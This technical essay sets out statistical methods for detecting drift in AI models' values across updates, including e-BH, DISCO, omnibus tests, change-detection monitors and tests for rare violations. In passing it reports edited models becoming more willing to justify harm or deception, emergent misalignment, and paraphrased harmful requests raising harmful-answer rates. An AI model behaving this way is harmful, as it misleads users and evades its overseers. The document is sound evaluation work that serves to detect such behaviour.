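Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg require all the p-values at once, but a developer who keeps releasing updates has to decide about each update before she knows how many will follow. The simplest solution is to spread the 5% over an endless series of tests. For example, cut-offs of $0.03/t^2$ for the $t$-th test add up to just under 5%, but the cut-off falls to 0.0003 by the tenth test and 0.000003 by the hundredth.

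Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing, from 2008, lets the evaluator earn back part of this budget. Each test costs some of it, and each reported change adds to it, because a longer list of reported changes can contain more false alarms at the same false discovery rate. LORD++, a later version, works like this with one possible schedule:

- The $t$-th test starts with a cut-off of $0.015/t^2$.
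- The first reported change adds $0.015/s^2$ to later cut-offs, where $s$ is the number of tests since that report.
- Every further reported change adds $0.03/s^2$.

If the tenth and eleventh tests both report a change, the cut-off for the twelfth is 0.034. With no reports it would be 0.0001.

Robertson and colleagues simulated streams of 1,000 tests. When only 1% of the hypotheses involved a real effect, uncorrected testing had a false discovery rate of 65%. LORD++ kept the rate below 5% and had much more power than a fixed spending schedule, unless real effects were very rare. That exception matters for value drift because, if most updates don't change a model's values, few reports will refill the budget, and the test may have little power left when an update finally does harm. In that case, a developer may be better off limiting how often false alarms occur, as changepoint monitors do.

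LORD++ also assumes independent p-values to control the false discovery rate. If every new version is compared with the same stored baseline answers, the p-values are not independent, because an unlucky baseline affects all the tests. Robertson and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical trials that keep adding treatments but reuse one control group. Running the old version again for each comparison avoids this, as it does in a betting test.

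### e-BH

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, replace the p-values in Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values, such as the wealth from a betting test. Their method, e-BH, sorts $m$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{k\alpha},$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest. It then reports the top $k$ dimensions. With twenty dimensions and a 5% limit, the largest e-value has to reach 400 if it is the only one reported, but two e-values of 200 are enough, or three of about 133. Suppose the five largest are 900, 250, 140, 90 and 30. The method reports three changes, because four would require a fourth e-value of at least 100.

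The guarantee holds under any dependence between the e-values, because the proof makes no assumption about how they are related. If the method reports $k$ changes, each false alarm adds $1/k$ to the share of reported changes that are false. Every reported e-value $e$ is at least $m/(k\alpha)$, so $1/k$ is at most $\alpha e/m$. The share is therefore at most the sum of $\alpha e/m$ over all unchanged dimensions. There are at most $m$ of these dimensions, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the expected share is at most $\alpha$.

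An evaluator can therefore run a betting test on each dimension, ask more questions about the dimensions that look most suspicious, and stop whenever she likes. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) confirms that e-BH remains valid when she does this. The drawback is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that the method's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target. In the earlier betting example, a single test needed about 110 items to reach a threshold of 20. With twenty dimensions, the threshold rises to 400 if only one has changed, which would take about 225 items, and to 40 if ten have changed, which would take about 140.

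### When a language model chooses what to test

All of these methods need hypotheses to test, and an evaluator may not know which values an update could affect. She can ask a language model to question the system and propose patterns in its behaviour, but such proposals are unreliable. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used Gemini, GPT and Claude models for this. One task was to find dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find when an image generator draws too many right-handed people.

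There was no list of correct answers, so the researchers tested each claimed pattern again with 100 new queries. For a false claim, the new p-value is above 0.5 about half the time, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of false claims. The estimated false discovery rates of the unaided methods were about 0.4 to 0.95, although one method averaged 0.27 on the text tasks. The next table gives averages and counts a pattern as "confirmed" if its new p-value is at most 0.05.

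| Method | False discovery rate, text | Confirmed patterns per run, text | False discovery rate, images | Confirmed patterns per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target model about itself | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| One query each on a fixed range of topics | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Repeated queries on those topics | 0.63 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive search for edge cases | 0.45 | 3.1 | 0.51 | 3.7 |
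| Investigator with a research log | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| Investigator followed by e-BH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| e-BH with a preset number of hypotheses | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

The simplest remedy is to use half of the queries to search for hypotheses and the other half to test them with e-BH, at a target false discovery rate of 0.1. Across the five unaided methods, this reduced the number of confirmed hypotheses by 36% on average, partly because the search had only half the queries. On the image tasks, the false discovery rate still reached 0.19 for hypotheses that came from asking the target model about itself. The researchers suggest that this happened because some hypotheses were not properly testable.

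e-BH also requires an upper limit on the number of hypotheses in advance. If the limit is 100 and the search tests only twenty, every e-value has to be five times as large as necessary. The evaluator can't simply use the final count, because that count may depend on the results, for instance if the search ends after a lucky streak. DISCO, the researchers' own method, gets around this by restricting what the searching model can see:

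1. The model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. The program sends a batch of queries to the target and computes a p-value.
3. It converts the p-value $p$ into an e-value, for example $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, and multiplies this by the hypothesis's earlier e-values.
4. It stops testing a hypothesis when the product reaches 50 or after three batches.
5. The model learns only which broad range each product falls in, and never sees the target's answers.
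6. When the queries run out, the program applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses actually tested, with a small adjustment.

Because the exact e-values are hidden, the number of hypotheses can depend on them only through their broad ranges, and the researchers can calculate the effect of those ranges. The guarantee can fail because an unchanged hypothesis may reach an e-value of 50 by luck, but the researchers estimate that it holds about 97% of the time. Some runs used a variant that has access to the exact e-values but provides a weaker guarantee.

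DISCO found over 60% more confirmed patterns than e-BH with a preset number of hypotheses. However, a simpler method did about as well as DISCO by reporting any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, without correcting for how many are tested. It found 7.9 confirmed patterns on text tasks and 5.9 on image tasks, with a false discovery rate of 0.01 on both. That rate exceeded its target only in simulations where real patterns were rare. The correction therefore matters most when a search tests many hypotheses and most of them are false, as is likely after a harmless update.

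The DeepMind experiments each examine one model, whereas *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model. For each of 135 topics, such as agreeableness, a language model reads 20 pairs of answers and describes how the versions differ. A second model then tries to use that description to tell the versions apart on new prompts, but is not told which version wrote which answer. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with the false discovery rate set at 5%, is used to select which of the 135 descriptions to keep.

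An average of 108 descriptions passed when a model had been trained extensively on another model's reasoning. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. After ten edits to a model's stored facts, 41 passed, and a recurring theme among them was a greater willingness to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. A description that passes helps tell the versions apart, but it often combines several differences, some of which may not be real. To confirm that a model has become more deceptive, an evaluator would still need a targeted test on new items.

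## Is it better to test for any change or for named values?

A targeted test, which checks only the values the evaluator names, is very sensitive to changes in those values but doesn't detect changes in others. An omnibus test, which checks for any change, can detect drift she did not foresee, but it needs more data and also reacts to changes that don't matter. How well each test performs depends on how the drift is spread across the dimensions she measures.

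### Four strategies on one example

Suppose she measures twenty value dimensions, each with its own items, so their noise is independent. She divides each measured drift by its standard error to get a z-score. The total shift is the sum of the squared true drifts, each measured in standard errors. This example sets it at 7.85, about 2.8², because a single test detects a drift of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. With 384 items per dimension, as in the earlier worked case, that total could come from a drift of 3 points on one dimension, 1.5 points on each of four, or about 0.7 points on each of the twenty.

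She can analyse the results in four ways, all with a false alarm rate of at most 5%:

- **Targeted test.** Look only at one dimension, and report a change if its z-score is beyond ±1.96.
- **Bonferroni.** Look at all twenty, and report each one whose z-score is beyond ±3.02.
- **Omnibus chi-square test.** Add up the squares of the twenty z-scores. If nothing has changed, the sum averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time.
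- **Average score.** Average the twenty z-scores, and report a change if the average is more than 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero.

The table gives the chance of detecting the drift. The figures for the targeted test apply when the named dimension has shifted, and those for Bonferroni include only alarms on shifted dimensions.

| Strategy | All on one dimension | Four dimensions, same direction | All twenty, same direction | All twenty, half up and half down |
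|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted test | 80% | 29% | 10% | 10% |
| Bonferroni | 41% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Omnibus | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Average score | 10% | 24% | 80% | 5% |

With a Bonferroni correction, a drift of 2.8 standard errors in one dimension is slightly below the cut-off of 3.02, so the test detects it only when noise adds at least 0.22, which happens 41% of the time. If the same drift is spread evenly over all twenty dimensions, each moves by only 0.63 standard errors and has a 0.8% chance of exceeding the cut-off. The chance that at least one of the twenty exceeds it is about 16%.

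The omnibus test performs the same wherever the drift is. The expected sum of squares rises from 20 to 27.85 in every column, but noise from all twenty dimensions gives the sum a standard deviation of about 8.4, so it exceeds 31.4 only 31% of the time.

Averaging twenty dimensions divides a drift on one of them by twenty but divides the noise only by the square root of twenty, which leaves a drift of 0.63 standard errors. This is how the overall score in Kaplan's preliminary run could stay level while single dimensions shifted. If all twenty dimensions move the same way, averaging keeps the whole drift and removes most of the noise. If half rise and half fall by the same amount, the drifts cancel, and a test on the average flags a change only as often as it would if nothing had drifted.

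When three to five dimensions shift together, the omnibus test is the best of the three strategies that need no named dimension. Other strategies beat it when the drift is on one dimension or spread evenly in one direction, but it never does very badly. To detect a drift on one dimension 80% of the time, Bonferroni needs 1.9 times as many items as the targeted test, the omnibus test needs 2.7 times as many, and the average score needs 20 times as many. If the drift is spread evenly in one direction, the average score needs no extra items, the omnibus test needs 2.7 times as many, and Bonferroni needs 6.5 times as many.

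The targeted test has 80% power only if she names the right dimension. If only one dimension has shifted, she needs a slightly better than even chance of naming it for the targeted test to do better than Bonferroni.

### Why no test is sensitive to everything

The omnibus test loses power as it covers more dimensions. It detects the same total shift 31% of the time with 20 dimensions, 14% with 100, and 7% with 1,000, which is barely above the false alarm rate.

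A cleverer test cannot avoid this. Janssen (2000), in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests*, proved that any test for unspecified changes has real power in only a limited number of directions. A direction is one way in which a distribution can change, such as a fall on honesty alone or a fall on honesty and fairness together. Take any set of orthogonal directions, meaning that a shift in one doesn't show up in the others. If a test has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, and $\text{power}_i$ is its power against a shift of up to $K$ standard errors in direction $i$, then

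$$\sum_i (\text{power}_i - \alpha)^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2} - 1\right).$$

For shifts of up to 2 standard errors and a 5% false alarm rate, the right side is about 2.5. A targeted test detects a shift of 2 standard errors 52% of the time, which is 47 points above the false alarm rate. Since 0.47² is 0.22, and 2.5/0.22 is about 11, no test can match the targeted test in more than eleven orthogonal directions at once. The limit is much looser for larger shifts, and at 2.8 standard errors it would allow 80% power in more than 200 directions. But text can change in far more ways than that, and in most of them an omnibus test's power will be close to 5%.

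More data makes any given change easier to detect because the standard error shrinks. But for shifts measured in standard errors, the limit holds at every sample size. Tests that adapt to the data have to divide their power in the same way.

Every omnibus test is therefore more sensitive to some changes than to others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores, can detect any change if the sample is large enough, but in practice it is most sensitive to a shift in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which changes their tests detect best and to choose tests that are sensitive to the changes they care about. An evaluator who compares embeddings of a model's answers could find this out by making known changes, such as turning some refusals into compliance, and checking how many answers her test needs to detect them.

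### Higher criticism

Some drifts may be too weak for Bonferroni and affect too few dimensions for a chi-square test. Higher criticism, a method that John Tukey described in class notes in 1976, looks for an unusual number of fairly small p-values. Tukey told of a young psychologist who was proud to find 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level, until a colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The statistic compares the two numbers:

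$$\text{HC} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\text{share significant} - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

The psychologist's value is −0.4. Tukey suggested a value of 2 as a sign that the results as a whole mean something. Reaching 2 would have taken 20 significant tests.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, compute the statistic at every cut-off up to some maximum and take the largest value. They prove that, as the number of independent tests grows, this method detects a small share of weak shifts whenever any method could. It doesn't require the number or size of the shifts to be specified in advance.

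In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million z-scores have shifted upwards by about 2 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction would detect at least one of them only about 40% of the time. The evidence is clearest at around 4 standard errors, well above the size of the shift, because chance produces so few z-scores that large. About 23 of the unchanged z-scores exceed that point, and the shifted ones add about 21, which puts the total more than four standard deviations above what chance alone would produce.

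*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows when each kind of test is best for a closely related problem with many possible effects. If the number of real effects is at least about the square root of the number tested, an omnibus test similar to the chi-square test is essentially optimal. If it is at most about the fourth root, multiple comparisons such as Bonferroni are essentially optimal. In between, both can fail where higher criticism succeeds. With 10,000 dimensions, this middle range runs from 10 shifted dimensions to 100. With 20 dimensions, it runs only from about two to about four, so higher criticism offers little advantage.

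Higher criticism is therefore more useful for scanning thousands of narrow features of a model's answers than for testing a list of twenty values. Even thousands of tests may be too few. In one of the harder cases Donoho and Jin calculate, ten billion tests would not raise the expected excess above what the statistic typically reaches by chance. A significant result doesn't identify which features changed. Features of the same answers are rarely independent, so an evaluator should set the threshold by shuffling the labels "old" and "new", as in other permutation tests.

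### What each kind of test misses

The strongest reason to use targeted tests is that their results are easy to act on. A developer who sees refusals of harmful requests fall by 5 points knows what has gone wrong and how badly. She can also decide in advance how large a fall would stop a release.

Tests for named values only cover the values somebody thought to name. Pope and colleagues found that a model with ten edited facts, one of them about Tirana, the capital of Albania, kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even on unrelated prompts. A list of values to test is very unlikely to have included this.

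With enough data, an omnibus test will reject the hypothesis of no change after almost any update. A developer who deliberately changes the model every week already knows that something has changed, so she learns nothing from the rejection. The test is more informative when nothing should have changed, for example when a provider says that a model is frozen.

An evaluator can also split the 5% between the two tests. If she tests one named dimension at 2.5% and runs the omnibus test on all twenty at 2.5%, the targeted test detects the drift in the example 71% of the time when it falls on the named dimension. If the drift is elsewhere, the omnibus test detects it 21% of the time. Each test has about 10 points less power than it would if run alone at 5%, but using both protects her against having named the wrong value.

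### Monitors that learn what has changed

A monitor can also start out broad and become more targeted as data arrive. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues built monitors that do this for a stream of texts or images. After each new text, the monitor goes through four steps:

1. Turn all the texts so far into lists of numbers.
2. Estimate when the stream is most likely to have changed.
3. Train a classifier to tell the texts before that moment from the texts after it.
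4. Bet that the classifier will score the next text higher than it scores a stored set of 30 texts from before the change.

The monitor passes its bets to an e-detector, which limits the rate of false alarms. That limit still holds when the monitor learns from the data, because the monitor sets each bet before it processes the next text and never trains on the stored texts.

They compared several ways of doing the first step. One monitor uses embeddings, and another uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an embedding down into separate features. A third, the concept monitor, has a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) list key phrases for each text, groups them into topics, and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model then turns these topics into yes-or-no questions and answers them for every text. An ensemble averages the embedding and concept monitors.

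For comparison, they ran fixed monitors, each of which measures texts along one direction chosen in advance. One is much like an omnibus test and measures how far each text is from typical earlier texts. Another, the informed monitor, is targeted and measures how similar each text is to a description of the true change.

| Data | Change | Fastest monitors | Fixed monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Concept, then ensemble | Slower than the learning monitors |
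| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concept | The informed monitor is in the next group, with embedding and autoencoder |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concept, with the other learning monitors close behind | Much slower |
| Clinical notes | Update of the AI system that drafts them | Ensemble and embedding | Much slower |

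On the reviews, the concept monitor took only slightly longer to detect the change than a monitor given the true difference between the two sets of embeddings. It soon settled on questions about whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. The informed monitor was slow, although its description of the change was correct. Its sentence about ambiance evidently did not quite match the direction the embeddings moved, so even a test aimed at the right change can be insensitive if the measure is poor.

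Of the three data sets, only the clinical notes involve a generative model's output. The researchers monitored how clinicians had edited the drafts of 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before a known update and 190 from the 60 days after it. The update changed the drafts' overall structure and made them shorter. Embeddings detected this broad change sooner, but the answers to the concept monitor's questions showed what had changed. For questions about unneeded content, such as whether the clinician had removed redundant sections, the average share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60%. Rheumatologists had independently reported that the drafts contained less unnecessary information. The hospital's AI team found the concept monitor more useful for deciding what to do next.

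The researchers simulated streams that never changed, using stored sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 texts, to find out how many the method needs. The average time to a false alarm was at least as long as intended in every setting except one, which combined 10 texts with a target of 10,000 observations between false alarms. With 30 texts, alarm times were distributed much as they would be if the monitor used the exact earlier distribution.

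The concept monitor cost between about \$1.60 and \$13.60 for a typical stream of a few hundred texts. Its results also depend on the language model that answers its questions, so an unannounced update to that model could look like a change in the stream. These monitors track whatever texts arrive, so they will also raise an alarm if users start asking different questions. An evaluator monitoring a model's values can avoid this by drawing items at random from a fixed pool and monitoring only the answers.

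### Describing the difference in words

When an omnibus test rejects the null hypothesis, somebody still has to find out what changed. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) treats this as a search for a phrase that fits one set of texts better than the other. It scores each phrase by classification accuracy, which is how often people shown one random text from each set would pick the right one as, say, "longer in sentence length". A phrase that fits both sets equally well scores 50%.

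In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), GPT-3 reads a few samples from each set and a statement of what the user wants to know, then proposes 60 descriptions. A smaller language model, trained to imitate human judgements, checks how well each description fits every text. The method keeps a description if the difference between the sets has a p-value of at most 0.001. This removes many bad proposals, but it isn't a fair test of the rest, because GPT-3 based them on samples from the same half of the data used to test them.

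*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of producing such descriptions for a pair of language models, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and finds the simpler one competitive with the other. In the simpler method, a language model notes the differences between the two answers to each prompt, and a program groups similar notes and has each group summarised in a sentence. The other method runs both models' answers through a third model and looks for internal features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

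Pope and colleagues tested whether their descriptions would identify a known change. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction, using only prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the sets of prompts produced such a description.

The method's findings depend heavily on the prompts, though. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, no description passed when the prompts were about personality and values. On 50 groups of prompts from BOLD, a data set designed to reveal stereotypes, about ten descriptions passed. They described a model that more often left answers blank or got facts wrong. An evaluator who had used only the personality and values prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

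### Exploring first and confirming on new items

A pattern found by searching needs to be tested on data that wasn't used in the search. If an evaluator picks the largest of twenty drifts and tests it on the same answers, her false alarm rate is 64%, the same as for twenty uncorrected tests. If she tests it on new items, the rate is 5% no matter how she chose it, whether by reading transcripts, asking a language model or running an omnibus test.

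Splitting the data looks wasteful, but it can increase power, because she can spend the second half of her budget on the dimensions that look most suspicious. In the example with twenty dimensions, 384 items on each make 7,680 in total. Suppose she does the following instead:

1. Test all twenty dimensions with 192 items each.
2. Select the four with the largest drifts in either direction.
3. Write 960 new items for each of the four.
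4. Test the four on the new items alone, with a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

If all the drift is on one dimension, the first stage selects that dimension as one of the four 74% of the time, and the second stage then detects the drift 97% of the time. The overall power is 72%, compared with 41% for Bonferroni on the same total number of items. If the drift is spread evenly over all twenty dimensions, the power is 24%, compared with 16% for Bonferroni.

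The gain comes from moving items to the selected dimension. If she gave that dimension only another 192 items, her power would be 23%, lower than with Bonferroni. The calculation also assumes that she can write 960 good items on any dimension at short notice, which may be harder than asking more questions from an existing pool.

The new data should consist of new items, not just new answers to the old ones. Pope and colleagues divide their data by prompt so that no prompt is used both to propose a description and to test it. Even new items can be too similar to the old ones. Madras and colleagues point out that a confirmed pattern may hold only for prompts generated the way theirs were. If an evaluator finds that a model has become less honest in role-played office emails, more emails of the same kind can confirm that finding, but she needs to test other situations to show that honesty has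 declined in general.

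## How can a rise in a rare violation be detected?

To detect a rise in a rare violation, an evaluator needs enough answers to see the violation many times. Suppose she collects 3,000 answers and finds none. The true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of giving 3,000 clean answers in a row ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). Over a million conversations a day, such a model would produce about 1,000 violations.

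Kaplan notes that open models often show rates below 1% for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave elsewhere. His example is a rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the earlier sample-size formula, a test with 80% power needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to detect that increase, and about 235,000 from each to detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

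The precision of the comparison depends on the number of violations observed. As long as both rates are low, detecting a doubling of the violation rate takes about 24 violations from the old version and 47 from the new, so a violation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many answers. Pairing the two versions' answers by item helps little unless both versions tend to violate on the same items. Kaplan points out that one well-known evaluation of emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so it has eight independent observations however many answers it collects.

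### Exact intervals and tests for small counts

When there are only a handful of violations, the evaluator can avoid the bell curve with a Clopper-Pearson interval, which includes every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For $x$ violations in $n$ answers, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

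With no violations, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or 0.12% for 3,000 answers. The 0.1% above is a one-sided bound, which uses 0.05 instead of 0.025. In 1,000 answers, the interval is 0.11% to 1.02% for 4 violations and 0.41% to 1.70% for 9.

To compare two versions, the evaluator can look only at the violations. Suppose each version gives 1,000 answers, and the old version commits 4 violations and the new one 9. If the rates are equal, each of the 13 violations was equally likely to come from either version, as in 13 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, has a probability of 0.27, so the evaluator can't report a rise even though the measured rate has more than doubled. Fisher's exact test, which is a permutation test on the 2,000 individual answers, gives the same p-value to two decimals.

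The coin-toss test is called the conditional test for two Poisson rates, and it also works when the two model versions gave different numbers of answers. Suppose a stored baseline has 10 violations in 100,000 answers and the new version has 6 in 20,000. The new version gave one sixth of all the answers, so if nothing has changed, each of the 16 violations had a 1 in 6 chance of coming from it. The probability that 6 or more did is 0.038. At the 5% level, a one-sided test chosen in advance would report a rise, but a two-sided test that doubles this probability would not.

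Small counts limit what any of these tests can detect. If two versions gave the same number of answers and the old one had no violations, the new one needs at least six for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 ($2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$). Exact tests are also conservative, so Fisher's test would need about 8% more answers than the 235,000 from the formula.

These calculations assume independent answers. With several answers per item, the evaluator should count the items with at least one violation, or shuffle whole items in a permutation test.

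### Charts of the gaps between violations

Weekly rates are of little use when most weeks have no violations, so quality engineers instead chart the number of answers between violations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the gaps average 10,000 answers, but they vary so much that a single short gap is only weak evidence of a rise. For example, a gap of ten answers or fewer follows about one violation in 1,000 at the normal rate and one in 500 if the rate has doubled.

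Adding up several gaps works better. At the normal rate, ten successive gaps have a 1% chance of totalling less than 41,300 answers. The chance is 32% if the rate has doubled and 79% if it has tripled.

A CUSUM can combine any number of gaps. After each violation, the evaluator updates

$$C = \max\left(0,\; C_{\text{previous}} + \ln 2 - \frac{\text{gap}}{10{,}000}\right),$$

which rises when the gap is shorter than about 6,900 answers. With an alarm threshold of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, false alarms come at least 100 violations apart on average, or a million answers. If the rate doubles, an alarm takes about 22 violations, or 110,000 answers. This assumes that the evaluator knows the normal rate. An estimate based on 25 violations would typically be off by 20%.

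### When false positives outnumber violations

Suppose a judge recognises every violation but also flags 1% of harmless answers. If the judge checks a million answers from a model with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, it flags 100 violations and about 10,000 harmless answers. If the violation rate doubles, the share of flagged answers rises only from 1.01% to 1.02%.

The next table gives the number of answers needed from each version for 80% power. The last column applies if people check every answer that the judge flags.

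| Violation rates | Judge without errors | Judge with 1% false positives | Flagged answers to check, per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 | about 60 |
| 0.4% and 0.9% | 4,050 | 10,400 | about 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 182,000 | about 270 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 16 million | about 2,400 |

The last comparison would be unreliable even with 16 million answers from each version. If the new version's style raised the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.01%, the flags would increase by as much as if violations had doubled. A constant judge bias cancels out in a comparison, but here the bias would have to stay constant to within a small fraction of a hundredth of a percentage point.

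#### Calibrating the judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, calibrate an imperfect judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance $\alpha$:

1. People label a small set of answers, and the judge scores the same set. This gives estimates of the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR).
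2. The evaluator converts the tolerance into the share of answers that the judge would flag at that failure rate, $\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$.
3. The judge scores a much larger set of answers.
4. The model passes if the flagged share is at least 1.645 standard errors below $\alpha'$.

The standard error includes the uncertainty of the calibration:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}},$$

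where $n_J$ is the number of answers in the larger set, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers that people labelled. The fewer labels there are, the harder it is to pass.

In simulations with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, this test with a good judge was more powerful than one using only the human labels, but less powerful than one given the judge's true error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's scores to reduce the noise in an estimate based on human labels, usually had more power too, but it provides less information about the judge.

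The method is poorly suited to rare failures. Feng and colleagues derive the condition for the judge to add statistical power. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers meets it only when the failure rate is above about 1.4%, assuming that the tolerance is close to the failure rate. Suppose a developer wants to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and people have labelled 10,000 acceptable answers for calibration. The estimated false positive rate then has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the tolerance. A model that never fails would fail this test about three times in four, even with unlimited judge scores. Without the judge, 3,000 human-labelled answers with no failures would be enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

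Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. Their test compares one model with a fixed tolerance. To compare two versions, an evaluator would have to calibrate the judge on both, unless she can assume that the judge's error rates have not changed.

#### Having people check the flags

When violations are rare, a second stage of human review greatly reduces the number of answers the developer must collect. In the last row of the table, people read about 2,400 flagged answers per version, and the developer collects 235,000 answers instead of 16 million. If the judge misses 10% of violations, the number collected rises only to about 262,000.

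The reviewers should not know which version wrote an answer, and they must be accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, they add about 24 false violations to each version's count, as many as the old version's real ones. The comparison is also valid only if the judge misses the same share of violations in both versions. A random sample of unflagged answers is a poor way to check this, because only about 1 in 100,000 would be a missed violation. The evaluator could instead test the judge on known violations written in each version's style.

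### Items that provoke the violation

An evaluator can also choose items on which the violation is common. If the old version commits the violation on 10% of these items and the new version on 20%, about 200 items are enough to detect the difference. Kaplan recommends questions on which a model's initial score is well away from the ends of the scale.

This measures the violation rate on provoking items, which may be only weakly related to the rate in use. Suppose that only 1 in 100,000 real conversations resembles the provoking items. A rise from 10% to 20% on those items then adds one violation per million conversations. If the overall rate was 1 in 10,000, that is an increase of only 1%. An update can also raise the rate in use without raising the rate on provoking items, if it causes violations in ordinary conversations unlike those items.

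Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. An update that makes a model slightly more sensitive to one phrase could therefore cause a large rise in harmful answers on one test item and almost none on its paraphrases.

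Provoking items are still useful as an early warning, because a rise in violations on them shows that the model's behaviour has changed. To estimate the effect on users, the evaluator would need to know how often similar requests occur in real use.

### Graded severity scores

A yes-or-no score doesn't record how close an answer came to a violation. Suppose a judge rates severity on a continuous scale, the ratings follow a bell curve, and the worst 1 in 10,000 answers count as violations. If the whole curve shifts enough to double the number of violations, the average rating rises by 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting that shift would take about 490 answers from each version, compared with 235,000 when only violations are counted.

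The saving depends on mild and severe cases shifting together. An update could make a model blunter without making it more dangerous, or add a rare dangerous behaviour without changing the average. The scale also needs room for ordinary answers to vary. When Kaplan had a judge rate answers from 1 to 7, 97% of the self-interest answers from the model trained on correct advice scored 7. The ratings showed a few changes that the yes-or-no labels had not, but did not show a fall in refusals that was visible in the labels. Graded scores can help compare two versions, but they measure average severity, which can rise without violations becoming more common.

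### Importance sampling

The remaining methods estimate how often one model produces a rare output. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time by comparing two such estimates requires each to have a standard error of about 18% of its value. Many published methods aim for much less precision, such as the correct order of magnitude.

Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random inputs, such as strings of Python code fragments, to very small models and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Using 4.3 billion samples, they measured true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

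The best methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for having done so. In Wu and Hilton's version, the evaluator changes the distribution of inputs. Later work keeps the prompt fixed and draws answers from an unsafe copy of the model. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the unsafe copy's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

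$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the unsafe copy produces a violation in one answer out of ten, and each violating answer is 1,000 times as likely as in the original model. The evaluator finds about 50 violations in 500 answers from the copy and counts each as 1/1,000 of a violation. The estimated rate for the original model is 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 13% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need about 556,000 answers for the same precision.

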